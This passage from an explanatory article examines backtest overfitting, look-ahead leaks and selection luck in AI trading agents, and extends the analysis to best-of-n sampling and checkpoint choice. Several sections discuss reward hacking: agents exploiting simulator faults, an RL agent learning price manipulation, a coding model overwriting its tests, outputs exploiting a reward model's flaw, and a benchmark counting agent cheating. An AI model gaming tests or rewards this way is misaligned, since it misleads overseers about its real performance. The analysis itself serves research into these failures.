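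Formulas can shift a data series back in time but not forward. The simulator computes each signal from prices up to day *t* and holds the resulting position only from day *t* + 1. A separate audit rejects any strategy that uses outside events, such as news, without a publication delay.

This design limits the model to strategies the registry can describe. It also depends on someone having marked every input correctly, which can be harder than it sounds. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar research system and the errors it let through. In one test of hourly bitcoin contracts, only one of 138 hypotheses passed, and it predicted each window's outcome from that window's trading volume, which isn't known until the window closes.

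### News that arrives too early

Timing errors are easy to make with news. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share for one day after a headline reports good earnings or a raised outlook, and bets against it after bad news. When Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded from one close to the next, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is 0.01%). With actual publication times and trades at the next opening price, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, which the first version had traded on at that day's 4 p.m. price, before the news was out.

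Wang's benchmark shows a trading agent each headline only after its publication minute. It covers the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. It also tests each run for leaks:

1. Save every reply the language model gave during the run.
2. Make three copies of the market, each with its own cut date, and replace all prices and headlines after that date with random ones.
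3. Replay the saved replies on each copy.
4. Compare everything the agent would have seen up to the cut with the original. Any difference means that future data reached the agent.

To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in four runs from each period, 48 leaks in all. One matched headlines by calendar date, one revealed the next day's return, one moved timestamps four hours early, and one dated some headlines three days early. When Wang placed the cuts at fixed fractions of each period, the check missed 12 leaks, all in 2026. The agents traded only every fifth day, and none of the 2026 cuts fell on a trading decision, so a leak lasting one day left no trace. After Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48. It raised no false alarms in 24 replays without leaks.

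### Faults in the scoring code

Look-ahead can also enter after trading ends, when a program computes the scores. In *AutoScientist-Quant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and Cambridge, found two such faults in evaluation code they had reused from earlier work on AI agents that search for trading signals. The code computed accuracy over the full sample instead of the test segment, so the feedback guiding the search included the future evaluation period. A filter had also failed, so the code scored models on their own training data.

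The earlier systems also gave agents feedback from the same period that supplied the final results, which added selection luck to the effect of the coding faults. The Google team corrected the code, ended the feedback period in June 2023, and kept the data from then to May 2026 for a final test. In the main comparison, on large Chinese companies, the two earlier agent systems then trailed the index after costs in all eight settings. The team published only corrected scores, so it is unclear how much the coding faults had raised the earlier systems' scores. The team's own system beat the index by up to 3.5% a year, but its Sharpe ratio relative to the index was 0.5, which over three years is less than one standard error above zero.

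Agents that write their own backtests make these errors often. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had four coding agents find data on the web and build a backtest for a simulated investor. In 25 of 120 sessions, the agent built the strategy the investor wanted. In 15 of those, it also kept its data within the cutoff date, and in 14 of those 15 it avoided look-ahead as well. None of those 14 sessions produced a list of trades from which a program could reproduce the reported returns. Recomputing results from the trade list takes little work and doesn't require knowing the right answer.

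### Models that remember the test period

Language models introduce a leak that no audit of the data can find. A model whose training text covers 2022 may have memorized how shares moved that year. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves and got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. For 2022, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a correlation of 0.52, and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B reached only 0.06.

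A model that remembers a period doesn't necessarily profit from it. Wang ran each period both with real names and with disguised tickers, dates and prices. In 43 matched pairs, the runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they also had more exposure to the market and picked shares no better. Real names did not improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts either.

The cleanest remedy is to use a model that never saw the later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of text from before a given year. Each model gets worse at predicting text the further past its cutoff the text was written, which suggests that later text was kept out of its training data. But 100 billion tokens is very little by current standards, so these models are probably much weaker than the ones people would want to trade with.

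Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to subtract the memory from an existing model. They run the model on two prompts. One contains the market data, and the other only urges the model to recall what happened to that share. Each prompt gives every possible next word a score *z*, and the method combines the two:

$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{memory}}$$

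Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by 1.0 with the data prompt and by 3.0 with the memory prompt. With α = 0.5, the combined lead is 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 0, so the model no longer favours buying. The method sets α separately for each share and date, and makes it higher when the model's answers from memory are more confident for that date than they usually are for that share.

The researchers tested this on five famous US shares, including Nvidia, from 2010 to 2020. It cut the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's accounts by 45% on average, and the Nvidia account fell from $1,089,000 to $237,000. It cut the final value of Phi-4-14B's accounts by 19%. Results for 2025, which is after both models' training data ended, hardly changed.

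This evidence is weaker than it looks. In 2025 α was zero on most dates, so the method did almost nothing. These shares also rose enormously in the earlier period, so any disturbance that made a model hold less of them would have lowered its profit, whether or not it removed memory. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of a change in profit is due to memory and how much to reasoning.

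They also compared eleven models. Without any correction, the models' ranking in 2010–2020 had an average correlation of 0.78 with their ranking in 2025. Subtracting memory raised this to 0.85. Hiding company names lowered it to 0.55, and a stronger warning in the prompt lowered it to 0.48. With eleven models and one later year, a gain of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. Testing on dates after the model's training is safer, but it leaves only a short record.

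### Companies missing from the data

Survivorship bias arises when a researcher tests a strategy on today's list of companies. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) measured it for an index of about 250 small Indian companies. An equally weighted portfolio of the current members would have returned 26.17% a year from 2016 to 2025, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.16. A portfolio of all 1,437 companies that had belonged to the index at some point returned 21.23%, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.06.

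The estimate is rough. The exchange does not publish past membership lists, so Ranse inferred them from how much money changed hands in each share. Ranse's larger portfolio also includes companies that joined the index later, which nobody could have known to buy in 2016. A third of the 1,437 companies had left the index because they grew too large, and omitting them probably lowers the backtest result rather than inflating it.

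The remedy is to use the list of companies as it stood on each date, including those that later failed. A dataset in which hardly any companies disappear is a warning sign. Wang's benchmark has this problem because its 56 shares are those of today's large companies. A portfolio holding them in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 fund, so an agent could have beaten the market that year by picking from the list at random.

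Gencay also started from a current list of companies, only eight of which drop out partway through. Gencay argues that this favours active strategies, which makes their failure more convincing. But it also favours the equally weighted portfolio, so that portfolio's pass is weaker evidence.

### Prices and costs that nobody could have had

A backtest usually assumes that every order goes through at a known price. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) tests one trading system under three assumptions about execution. With ideal execution, 97% of orders went through and the average return was 48.6%. With realistic execution, 88% went through, the return was 42.3%, and the cost of getting worse prices than expected was 16 times as high. With delays added, 72% went through and the return fell to 33.0%. The Sharpe ratio under realistic execution was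 still an implausibly high 7.7, so the differences between the settings are more informative than the returns.

Large orders also move the price against the trader. Wang's simulator, like Gencay's, uses a square-root rule for this market impact. If σ is the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the average daily trading volume, then

$$\text{impact} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

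If a share has a daily volatility of 2%, an order for 0.25% of daily volume costs 10 basis points in impact to buy and 10 to sell. A strategy that earns 30 basis points per trade before impact would then make a profit of 10. With an order four times as large, impact costs 20 each way and the strategy loses 10. A backtest that ignores impact would show the same percentage profit at either size. Wang's simulator also rejects any order above 1% of daily volume.

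Researchers often don't know the true trading cost, so they can rerun a backtest at half and double the assumed cost, as Gencay did. Zhang rejected two strategies because they failed at double the assumed cost, though no one had yet measured the real cost. Zhang now reports the breakeven cost, at which the profit disappears, and a trader can compare that with real quotes.

### The same strategy on five engines

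Most researchers run backtests on software someone else wrote. Yin and colleagues compared five backtest engines by running 15 strategies on each, using 180 large US companies from 2020 to 2024. The one strategy without trading costs gave identical results on all five. With costs, total returns differed between engines by less than 0.5% for most strategies, but by up to 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign on every engine.

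The researchers equate the largest gap, 3.71%, with $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That seems too high, because the gap is a relative difference in total return over five years. The same strategy's returns varied across engines by about one percentage point over the whole period, or roughly $2 million a year.

The team got this close agreement only after repairing one engine and excluding three others. Backtrader, the engine they repaired, divides the user's commission by 100 by default, so a fee of 18 basis points becomes 0.18 basis points. It also rejected purchases that relied on money from sales later in the queue. NautilusTrader, one of the excluded engines, stopped after 62 of 1,258 trading days without an error message. A researcher using either engine alone could have produced a believable chart and had no reason to doubt it.

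Yin and colleagues recommend checking results on at least two other engines. This catches errors in one engine but not errors in data that all of them share. Their own data have survivorship bias, because they included only companies with complete price histories, and a company that failed in 2022 has no complete history. They state that this selection eliminates concerns about survivorship bias, but all five engines would produce the same inflated result.

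### Market exposure mistaken for skill

A strategy that mostly holds shares will make money when the market rises. The simulated profit may be accurate, but an investor could have earned it more cheaply with an index fund. The standard check is to regress the strategy's returns on those of the market and of common investment styles. Wang used four such factors:

$$r_t = a + b_1\,\text{market}_t + b_2\,\text{size}_t + b_3\,\text{growth}_t + b_4\,\text{momentum}_t + e_t$$

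Here *r* is the return above the risk-free rate, each *b* measures exposure to one factor, and *a* is alpha, the part of the return that the factors do not explain. Across 91 runs of six language models, no alpha was statistically significant. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return. A single run is a weak test because its alpha had a standard error of about 7% a year. The average alpha over all runs is more informative, and it was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

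Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 would mean no skill. Wang tested only small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better.

Zhang found a more misleading case in a strategy that traded S&P 500 options. It had passed every validation test, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its payoff came from the index's own movement, and the remainder was too uncertain to count as a profit. Zhang also suggests testing each rule together with its opposite. In one search, buying after a 20-day fall and buying after a 20-day rise both passed the first stage, because the funds had gone up during that period.

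### Simulator faults and reward hacking

A strategy that profits from a simulator fault is the closest trading counterpart of reward hacking. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, uses the term for policies that exploit quirks of a backtester or its cost model. Gencay's oracle resembles a coding model that overwrites its tests. Both get high scores that are unrelated to the intended result and repeat on every rerun, whereas an overfitted strategy's score falls on new data.

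Reinforcement learning can find such an opening in a simulator without any hint that it exists. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026), an agent traded in a simulated market where its own orders moved the price, and large orders moved it less per share than small ones. It learned to profit by buying and then selling the same shares. For example, suppose an order moves the price by the square root of its size. If the price starts at $100, sixteen one-share purchases cost $101, $102 and so on up to $116, or $1,736 in total. Selling all sixteen at once lowers the price by only $4, to $112, and brings in $1,792. The agent gets the same reward whether real prices behave this way, which would mean it has discovered market manipulation, or the $56 profit exists only in the simulator.

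Gencay and Wang planted their leaks by hand to test the safeguards, so their experiments don't show how often an AI agent would exploit such a leak on its own. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures this for machine-learning research by placing shortcuts in tasks that agents can also solve honestly and counting how often they cheat.

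## Comparing backtests with later and live results

One way to check whether a backtest overstated a strategy's performance is to compare it with the strategy's results on later data. Several teams have done this for dozens or hundreds of strategies at once. Most of them simulated the later results too, so their comparisons capture selection luck and changes in the market, but not simulator errors that affect both periods equally.

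### 888 algorithms from Quantopian

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) looked for features of the backtest that predicted later performance, using 888 Quantopian algorithms with at least six months of data from after they were written.

The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results, a correlation below 0.16. Volatility, maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) and whether the algorithm hedged were better predictors. The more backtests an author had run on an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as would be expected if authors were selecting lucky backtests. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation in later results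 among algorithms not used to train it.

Short tests weaken any such relationship, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of data has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-year backtest without overfitting would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results. With a standard deviation of 1, it would explain about 28%. The observed figure is below both, so overfitting probably made these backtests much less informative.

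### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other institutions, usually on the basis of a backtest. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared backtested and live results for 215 such strategies from 15 banks. The strategies averaged 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live returns. The median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 to 0.31, according to LeCompte in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios.

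Individual bad luck cannot explain this. Over 4.6 years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.47. About one of the 215 strategies would have had a negative live ratio if they all had a true ratio of 1.20, and about 54 would have if they all had a true ratio of 0.31. The actual number was 65, which suggests that the strategies were generally mediocre. However, many of them were live at the same time, so they may have shared some bad luck.

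The financial crisis of 2008–2009 does not explain much of the fall either. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median fall was still 62% when the researchers compared only the last three years of each backtest with the first three live years.

Performance fell by about 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies, those with many rules, filters and parameters, than for the simplest. More parameters give a bank more combinations to try, so this is consistent with banks selecting strategies whose backtests did well by luck. The evidence is indirect, because complexity is only a proxy for the number of trials, and complex strategies may also have differed in what they traded.

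*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) studied 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. With every strategy rescaled to a volatility of 10%, the average return before trading costs fell from 4.1% in the last year before launch to 1.0% in the first year after it, which correspond to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. (The median of 1.20 in the earlier study isn't comparable, because it covers whole backtests.) As with the Quantopian algorithms, the backtests were a better guide to risk than to profit. Volatility was higher after launch for 49% of strategies, about what chance would give.

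Liu also grouped the strategies into fifths by how well similar ones had done in the year before launch, relative to their long-run average. After launch, returns rose by about 0.8 percentage points in the lowest fifth and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two highest. If a bank launches a momentum strategy after an excellent year for momentum, the recent part of its backtest will look unusually good even if the bank tested only one version, so counting trials would not correct for this effect.

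Liu proposes subtracting five percentage points from the expected return for every standard deviation by which the pre-launch year was unusually good. That deduction seems too large. In a normal distribution, the averages of the lowest and highest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The results of those two groups differed by about five points, which supports a deduction of about two points per standard deviation.

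There is only weak evidence for a further claim, that marketed backtests mostly reflect conditions shared by similar strategies and contain little information about skill. A backtest return one point higher predicted a live return 0.14 points higher, but only 0.03 points higher when the live return was measured relative to similar strategies. These two figures are in different units, because Liu rescaled the first live return to 10% volatility but not the second. When Liu instead controlled for similar strategies' returns, the 0.14 figure barely changed.

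### Separating luck from copying

The bank data cannot show how much of the fall came from luck in the backtests and how much from other traders finding the same patterns, because each backtest ends when its strategy launches. Academic papers usually appear several years after the last data they use, and that gap makes it possible to separate the two causes.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) used the gap to study 97 published predictors of share returns. For most predictors, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest.

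| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that compares each predictor's later returns with its earlier ones, so they differ slightly from the 31% and 55% calculated from the averages.

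Selection luck inflates returns only in the original sample, because later months played no part in choosing the predictor, so its whole effect should disappear as soon as the sample ends. Traders who learn of a pattern from the published paper can't act on it until publication. The 26% fall before publication is therefore an estimate of selection luck, and the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication is an estimate of the effect of copying.

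The division between luck and publication is not exact, because papers circulate as drafts and some traders may have acted before publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck and 32 points as a lower limit on the effect of publication. Both limits hold only if nothing else changed, but trading also became cheaper over these decades, which could have eroded the returns anyway. Returns still fell after publication when the researchers allowed for a general trend over time.

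They also found more direct signs of copying. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected shares, and short selling increased among those the predictor expected to do poorly. A published predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors. Selection luck would not cause these changes. The size of each effect is still disputed. Liu cites a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues that attributes most of a 43% decline to overfitting.

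Luck explains a fall of at most 26% for the published predictors, far less than the total fall for the bank strategies. The academic samples averaged 27 years, compared with fewer than 11 for the banks' backtests, so luck could inflate their averages less. The fall for the bank strategies also includes any effect of copying and changing markets. The customary 50% discount would have been about right for the published predictors after publication, but much too small for the bank strategies.

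### Whether the safeguards predicted failure

These studies show that strategies perform worse on average than their backtests, but an investor also wants to know which strategies will do so. To test whether the deflated Sharpe ratio or the probability of backtest overfitting can predict this, a researcher needs a record of every trial and later data that wasn't used in the search for a strategy. Even basic requirements are often missing. The survey *Agentic Trading* found that only 50 of the 80 AI trading systems it examined most closely had a reported data split that preserved time order.

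Gencay had both the trial log and the later data. For US shares, the design and later periods were the same as in the oracle test. For the funds, the design period was 2007 to 2016 and the later period was 2017 to 2025.

| Search | Design Sharpe ratio | Deflated Sharpe ratio | Probability of overfitting | Later Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US shares | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
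| Claude Sonnet 5, US shares | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 39 funds | 0.37 | — | 0.80 | −0.23 |

In the first search, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies. The best one bet against recent price moves and used trading volume. It later returned 4.7% over four years, compared with 40.8% for holding all the shares equally. It still ranked ahead of the other candidates, most of which lost money. The probability of overfitting depends only on rank, so it didn't indicate that the profit would nearly vanish.

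The deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, a mild warning because it fell short of the usual 0.95. The James–Stein estimate would have been more useful. The luck threshold after 102 trials was 1.21, which implies that the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, barely more than the 0.45 that noise alone would produce over five years. If the candidates averaged zero, the James–Stein estimate for the winner is about 0.22. This is close to the measured 0.18, but the match is partly luck, because four years of data measure a Sharpe ratio only to within about ±1.

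In the search across 39 funds, which held shares, bonds, commodities and currencies, Gencay estimated a 0.80 probability of overfitting before looking at the later data, in which the winning candidate lost money. This result supports the measure only modestly, because the drop from 0.37 to −0.23 is about 1.3 standard errors and, as Gencay notes, the probability is a coarse estimate with about 20 candidates.

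Five shorter searches by GPT-4.1 had the opposite result. Each ran 18 trials and chose a strategy from the same family, with a deflated Sharpe ratio between 0.15 and 0.29. All five strategies later made money, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, so the strategy with the highest deflated ratio did worse than five with much lower ones. But the five were so alike that they amount to little more than one observation, and holding all the shares equally gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years.

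Gencay also tested a trading idea fixed before any results were known, and its Sharpe ratio on the 39 funds fell from 0.34 to −0.15. Fixing an idea in advance removes the need to correct for a search, but the idea can still be wrong. A portfolio with random weights made 23% on the same funds over the nine later years, so a profit on fresh data is not enough to show skill. Together, these cases are too few to show how well either safeguard predicts failure.

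### An options rule and its only holdout test

Zhang used a stricter process, in which a strategy had to pass tests in two successive periods before being tested once on a third. A language model produced a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, if the price was high enough, the rule was to sell insurance against a fall in the fund that day, with a cap on the possible loss.

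| Period | Approximate length | Trades | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 18 months | 221 | 2.94 |
| Validation | 6 months | 43 | 3.34 |
| Holdout | 6 months | 72 | 0.26 |

The rule still made a small profit in the holdout and met eight of nine requirements, but Zhang rejected it because it lost money in one half of the period. A researcher who accepted any rule with a validation ratio above 3 would have traded it.

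The drop in the Sharpe ratio from 3.34 in validation to 0.26 in the holdout is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks. The difference between two six-month Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 2, so the drop is only about 1.5 standard errors. The rule may have been overfitted, or it may be moderately good and have had a lucky validation period followed by a poor holdout period. Six months is also an especially short test for a strategy that sells insurance.

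Zhang reports about two dozen research campaigns. In the two that tested a strategy on holdout data, the strategy failed. In another, a rule based on a chart pattern met all nine discovery requirements and then lost 0.22% per trading day in validation. Two results met the standards Zhang had set in advance. One was that shares with an unusually high proportion of off-exchange trading tended to do worse afterward. Zhang presents both as research findings rather than strategies ready to trade.

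### Nine language models and hundreds of signals

*AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison with newer models. Nine language models developed trading signals for Chinese shares, usually about 100 per campaign, with up to five backtests per signal. The researchers then scored the signals on held-back data. The average Sharpe ratio was lower on the held-back data than in development in all 26 campaigns with both figures. The table groups those campaigns by how the models chose their ideas and gives the averages for each group.

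| How the model chose ideas | Development Sharpe ratio | Held-back Sharpe ratio | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 2.24 | 0.81 | 64% |
| Within assigned topics | 2.39 | 1.52 | 37% |
| One after another, with access to its earlier ideas | 1.60 | 0.95 | 41% |

Models that chose their ideas freely often returned to the same theme. Three quarters of Claude Opus 5.5's ideas concerned liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a share, and its average ratio fell from 2.22 to −0.06. A hundred signals on one theme provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests, so the whole campaign can fail if that theme disappoints. Besides selection luck, the falls may have come from changes in the market or from the models having memorized parts of the development period.

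The development scores still contained useful information. Among the nine models that chose freely, the average development and held-back ratios had a correlation of about 0.8, or 0.65 with the weakest model excluded. Averaging many signals removes some of the noise that hides this relationship for a single strategy.

A larger search inflates the winning signal's score, but it can also find a better signal. In a separate experiment with four models, Deng and colleagues used development results to choose among the first few versions of each signal. Choosing from ten versions instead of two raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on held-back data from 20.9 to 26.4, and the other three models improved too. Later versions drew on feedback from earlier ones, so some of the gain came from revision rather than selection.

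### How many years it takes to know

The t-statistic is the annual Sharpe ratio (SR) times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a steady edge needs about (*t*/SR)² years to reach a given *t*. In Gencay's example, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years to reach a t-statistic of 2. After eleven years, about half of such strategies would still have a measured t-statistic below 2, because luck can also lower a result. The last column of the table gives the time needed for an 80% chance of exceeding 2.

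| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of exceeding 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Recording returns daily instead of monthly hardly improves the estimate of a strategy's average return, because that average depends on how far the strategy's value moved over the whole period.

Traders can demonstrate an edge sooner if they make more independent trades. Suppose the average profit on a trade is 2% of the standard deviation of that profit. With 100 independent trades a year, the annual Sharpe ratio is 0.02 × √100 = 0.2, and with 10,000 it is 2.0. A trader making 10,000 trades a year can therefore demonstrate this edge in a year or two, while one making 100 could not do so in a lifetime.

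Combining strategies has a similar effect. LeCompte, in *Alternative Beta Live*, summarizes a later study in which 349 strategies from 17 banks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 from 2008 to 2017. This ratio almost certainly describes all the strategies combined, because the return was 0.80% a year, which implies a volatility below 1%. Over ten years, a ratio of 0.88 gives a t-statistic of about 2.8. A single strategy with the earlier study's median live ratio of 0.31 would need about four decades to reach a t-statistic of 2.

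Refuting an exaggerated claim takes much less time than confirming a modest edge. If a backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and the true ratio is zero, the expected gap between the backtested and live ratios reaches two standard errors after (2/1.5)² ≈ 1.8 years.

### Paper trading and staged capital

In paper trading, a firm runs a finished strategy on live market data but only simulates the orders. This prevents look-ahead because tomorrow's prices do not exist yet, so even a language model cannot have memorized them. It also shows whether the data arrive on time and the software works. It cannot show whether real orders would have been filled at the assumed prices, or how far they would have moved the market.

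A few months of paper trading are also weak evidence of profit. Quantopian required at least six months of out-of-sample data, a figure that Wiecki called "rather arbitrary". Over six months, a worthless strategy has about a 24% chance of an annualized Sharpe ratio above 1. If a firm paper-trades 20 independent worthless strategies for six months and funds the best, it can expect that strategy's ratio to be about 2.7. Choosing the best is another search, so the firm also needs to correct for those 20 trials.

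With staged capital, an investor starts with a small amount of real money and adds more as results come in, much as an AI developer may release a model to a small group first. Real trades reveal fees, failed orders and the difference between expected and actual prices. But a small first stage understates market impact. Under the square-root rule, orders at 1% of the intended size have a tenth of the impact per share, so a strategy that makes money in the first stage can lose money at full size.

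Live trading results are more informative if the firm also simulates the strategy over the same days. Suppose a strategy has a volatility of 10% a year. After three months of live trading, the estimate of its average annual return has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is too large for the estimate to be much use. Subtracting the simulated returns from the live ones removes most of the effect of market movements, because they affect both. If the difference has a volatility of 1% a year, the firm can estimate its annual average from the same three months with a standard error of 2 points. A serious error in simulated prices or costs can therefore show up within months, while it may take years to detect that a strategy was selected because its backtest was lucky.

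Trading with real money does not shorten those years, but starting with a small amount limits the loss while the investor waits. It also helps to set a realistic forecast in advance, as Man Group does by allowing for some decline from the backtest. If the backtest ratio was 1.5 and the corrected estimate is 0.3, a live ratio of 0.3 matches the forecast, although it would look like a failure compared with the backtest.

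The investor should also decide in advance when to add money, because each extra check is another chance for a worthless strategy to pass by luck. If the rule is to add money the first time the t-statistic exceeds 2, a worthless strategy has about a 2% chance of passing a single check, but about a 12% chance of passing at least one of 20 quarterly checks over five years.

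## Correcting the score of an AI output chosen as the best of many

Finance's correction for selection luck applies almost unchanged when AI developers choose the best of many candidates. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. Developers also choose among whole models when they keep the best of the copies saved during training, called checkpoints, or submit several versions to a leaderboard and publish the one that scores highest.

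### Discounting the best of n answers

Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score for each answer is its quality plus an error that has the same distribution and is independent of quality.

1. A score is the sum of quality and error, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.414.
2. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, so the best of 16 answers should score 1.766 × 1.414 = 2.50. (The approximation K(16) is slightly higher, at 1.80.)
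3. Quality accounts for half the variance in scores, so on average it accounts for half of the winner's score, or 1.25.
4. The highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.241, so the best of 1,000 answers should score 4.58 and have a quality of 2.29.

Taking these scores at face value overestimates the winner's quality by 1.25 in a set of 16 answers and by 2.29 in a set of 1,000. Both the overestimate and the winner's actual quality grow with the size of the set, so choosing from more answers still helps, although going from 16 to 1,000 raises the winner's quality by only 1.04.

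A developer can estimate how much to discount the score by having people grade a random sample of answers and measuring how much quality rises with the score. Rescoring the same answers would not help, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. The discount works because the model's errors vary between answers independently of their quality, much as luck varies between backtests.

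### Checkpoints and leaderboards

When a test is small, luck has a large effect on which checkpoint scores best. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a team that compared checkpoints on 36 questions. When the team retested the best checkpoints on 500 samples, the scores fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. At an accuracy of about 30%, a score on 36 questions has a standard error of 7.6 points. If the checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the best of three to eight would produce a fall of about 7 to 11 points.

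One version of the model was still the best of its family on the larger test. But two evaluations of it, each on 500 samples, gave 30.8% and about 23.1%, and the team had not settled which to trust. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so something besides chance probably caused it.

Choosing a checkpoint may not be worthwhile. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models trained on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Larger validation sets led to better choices, but the researchers could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one. They also found that measuring the gain on the same questions used to choose the checkpoint can exaggerate it. They recommend settling on a checkpoint before testing it on new questions, as a trader would test a strategy on held-out data.

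To correct a checkpoint's score, a developer needs to know how noisy the scores are. Training the same model several times would show this, but it takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores vary more between neighbouring checkpoints also vary more when researchers change the random starting point or the order of the training data. The variation in scores across the last few checkpoints of a single run therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the noise.

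Undisclosed tests can also inflate leaderboard scores. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some developers could test several versions privately and publish only the best. In its simulations of up to 50 private versions, a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one that entered only once.

Part of the winner's advantage is real, because the versions differ in skill. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the leaderboard adds noise with the same standard deviation. The best of 50 would score about 32 points above the developer's average on the leaderboard, but its true score would be only about 16 points above. A rival's only model, with a true score 20 points above that average, would usually rank lower despite being better. Readers could correct for this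 if developers disclosed every version they tested.

A fresh sample does not remove every error, though. *PragReST* (2026) trained a model to understand implied meaning, saved a checkpoint after every training step, and chose among the checkpoints using newly generated questions. But the same judge that had supplied the training reward also scored the checkpoints, so the procedure would still favour one that had learned to exploit the judge. The paper reported its final results on separate benchmarks, which might reveal such exploitation.

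### Adding one rare flaw

Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains something the reward model badly overrates, such as a confident but empty argument. That answer gets a very high score, although its true quality is 0, the same as an average answer's. Whenever such an answer appears in the set, it is chosen as the best.

If each answer has a 0.1% chance of containing the flaw, the chance that at least one of n answers contains it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for 16 answers and 63% for 1,000. When the flaw can occur, the winner's average quality is its quality without the flaw multiplied by the chance that no answer contains it. For 1,000 answers, this is 2.29 × 0.368 = 0.84.

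| Answers | Winner's score without the flaw | Winner's quality without the flaw | Chance the flaw appears | Winner's quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The quality of the highest-scoring output among n samples peaks at about 1.6 near n = 130 and then falls, so the output chosen from 1,000 samples is worse than the one chosen from 16. A discount based on n cannot correct this, because it lowers every score in the set by the same rule and the flawed output still ranks first.

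An answer that exploits the flaw can win without scoring so high that it might arouse suspicion, like a two-digit Sharpe ratio. If it scored 5, it would have the top score in about four fifths of the sets of 1,000 answers that included it once. That score would not look strange, since the best of 1,000 honest answers exceeds 5 about 18% of the time.

### How true reward rose and fell in experiments

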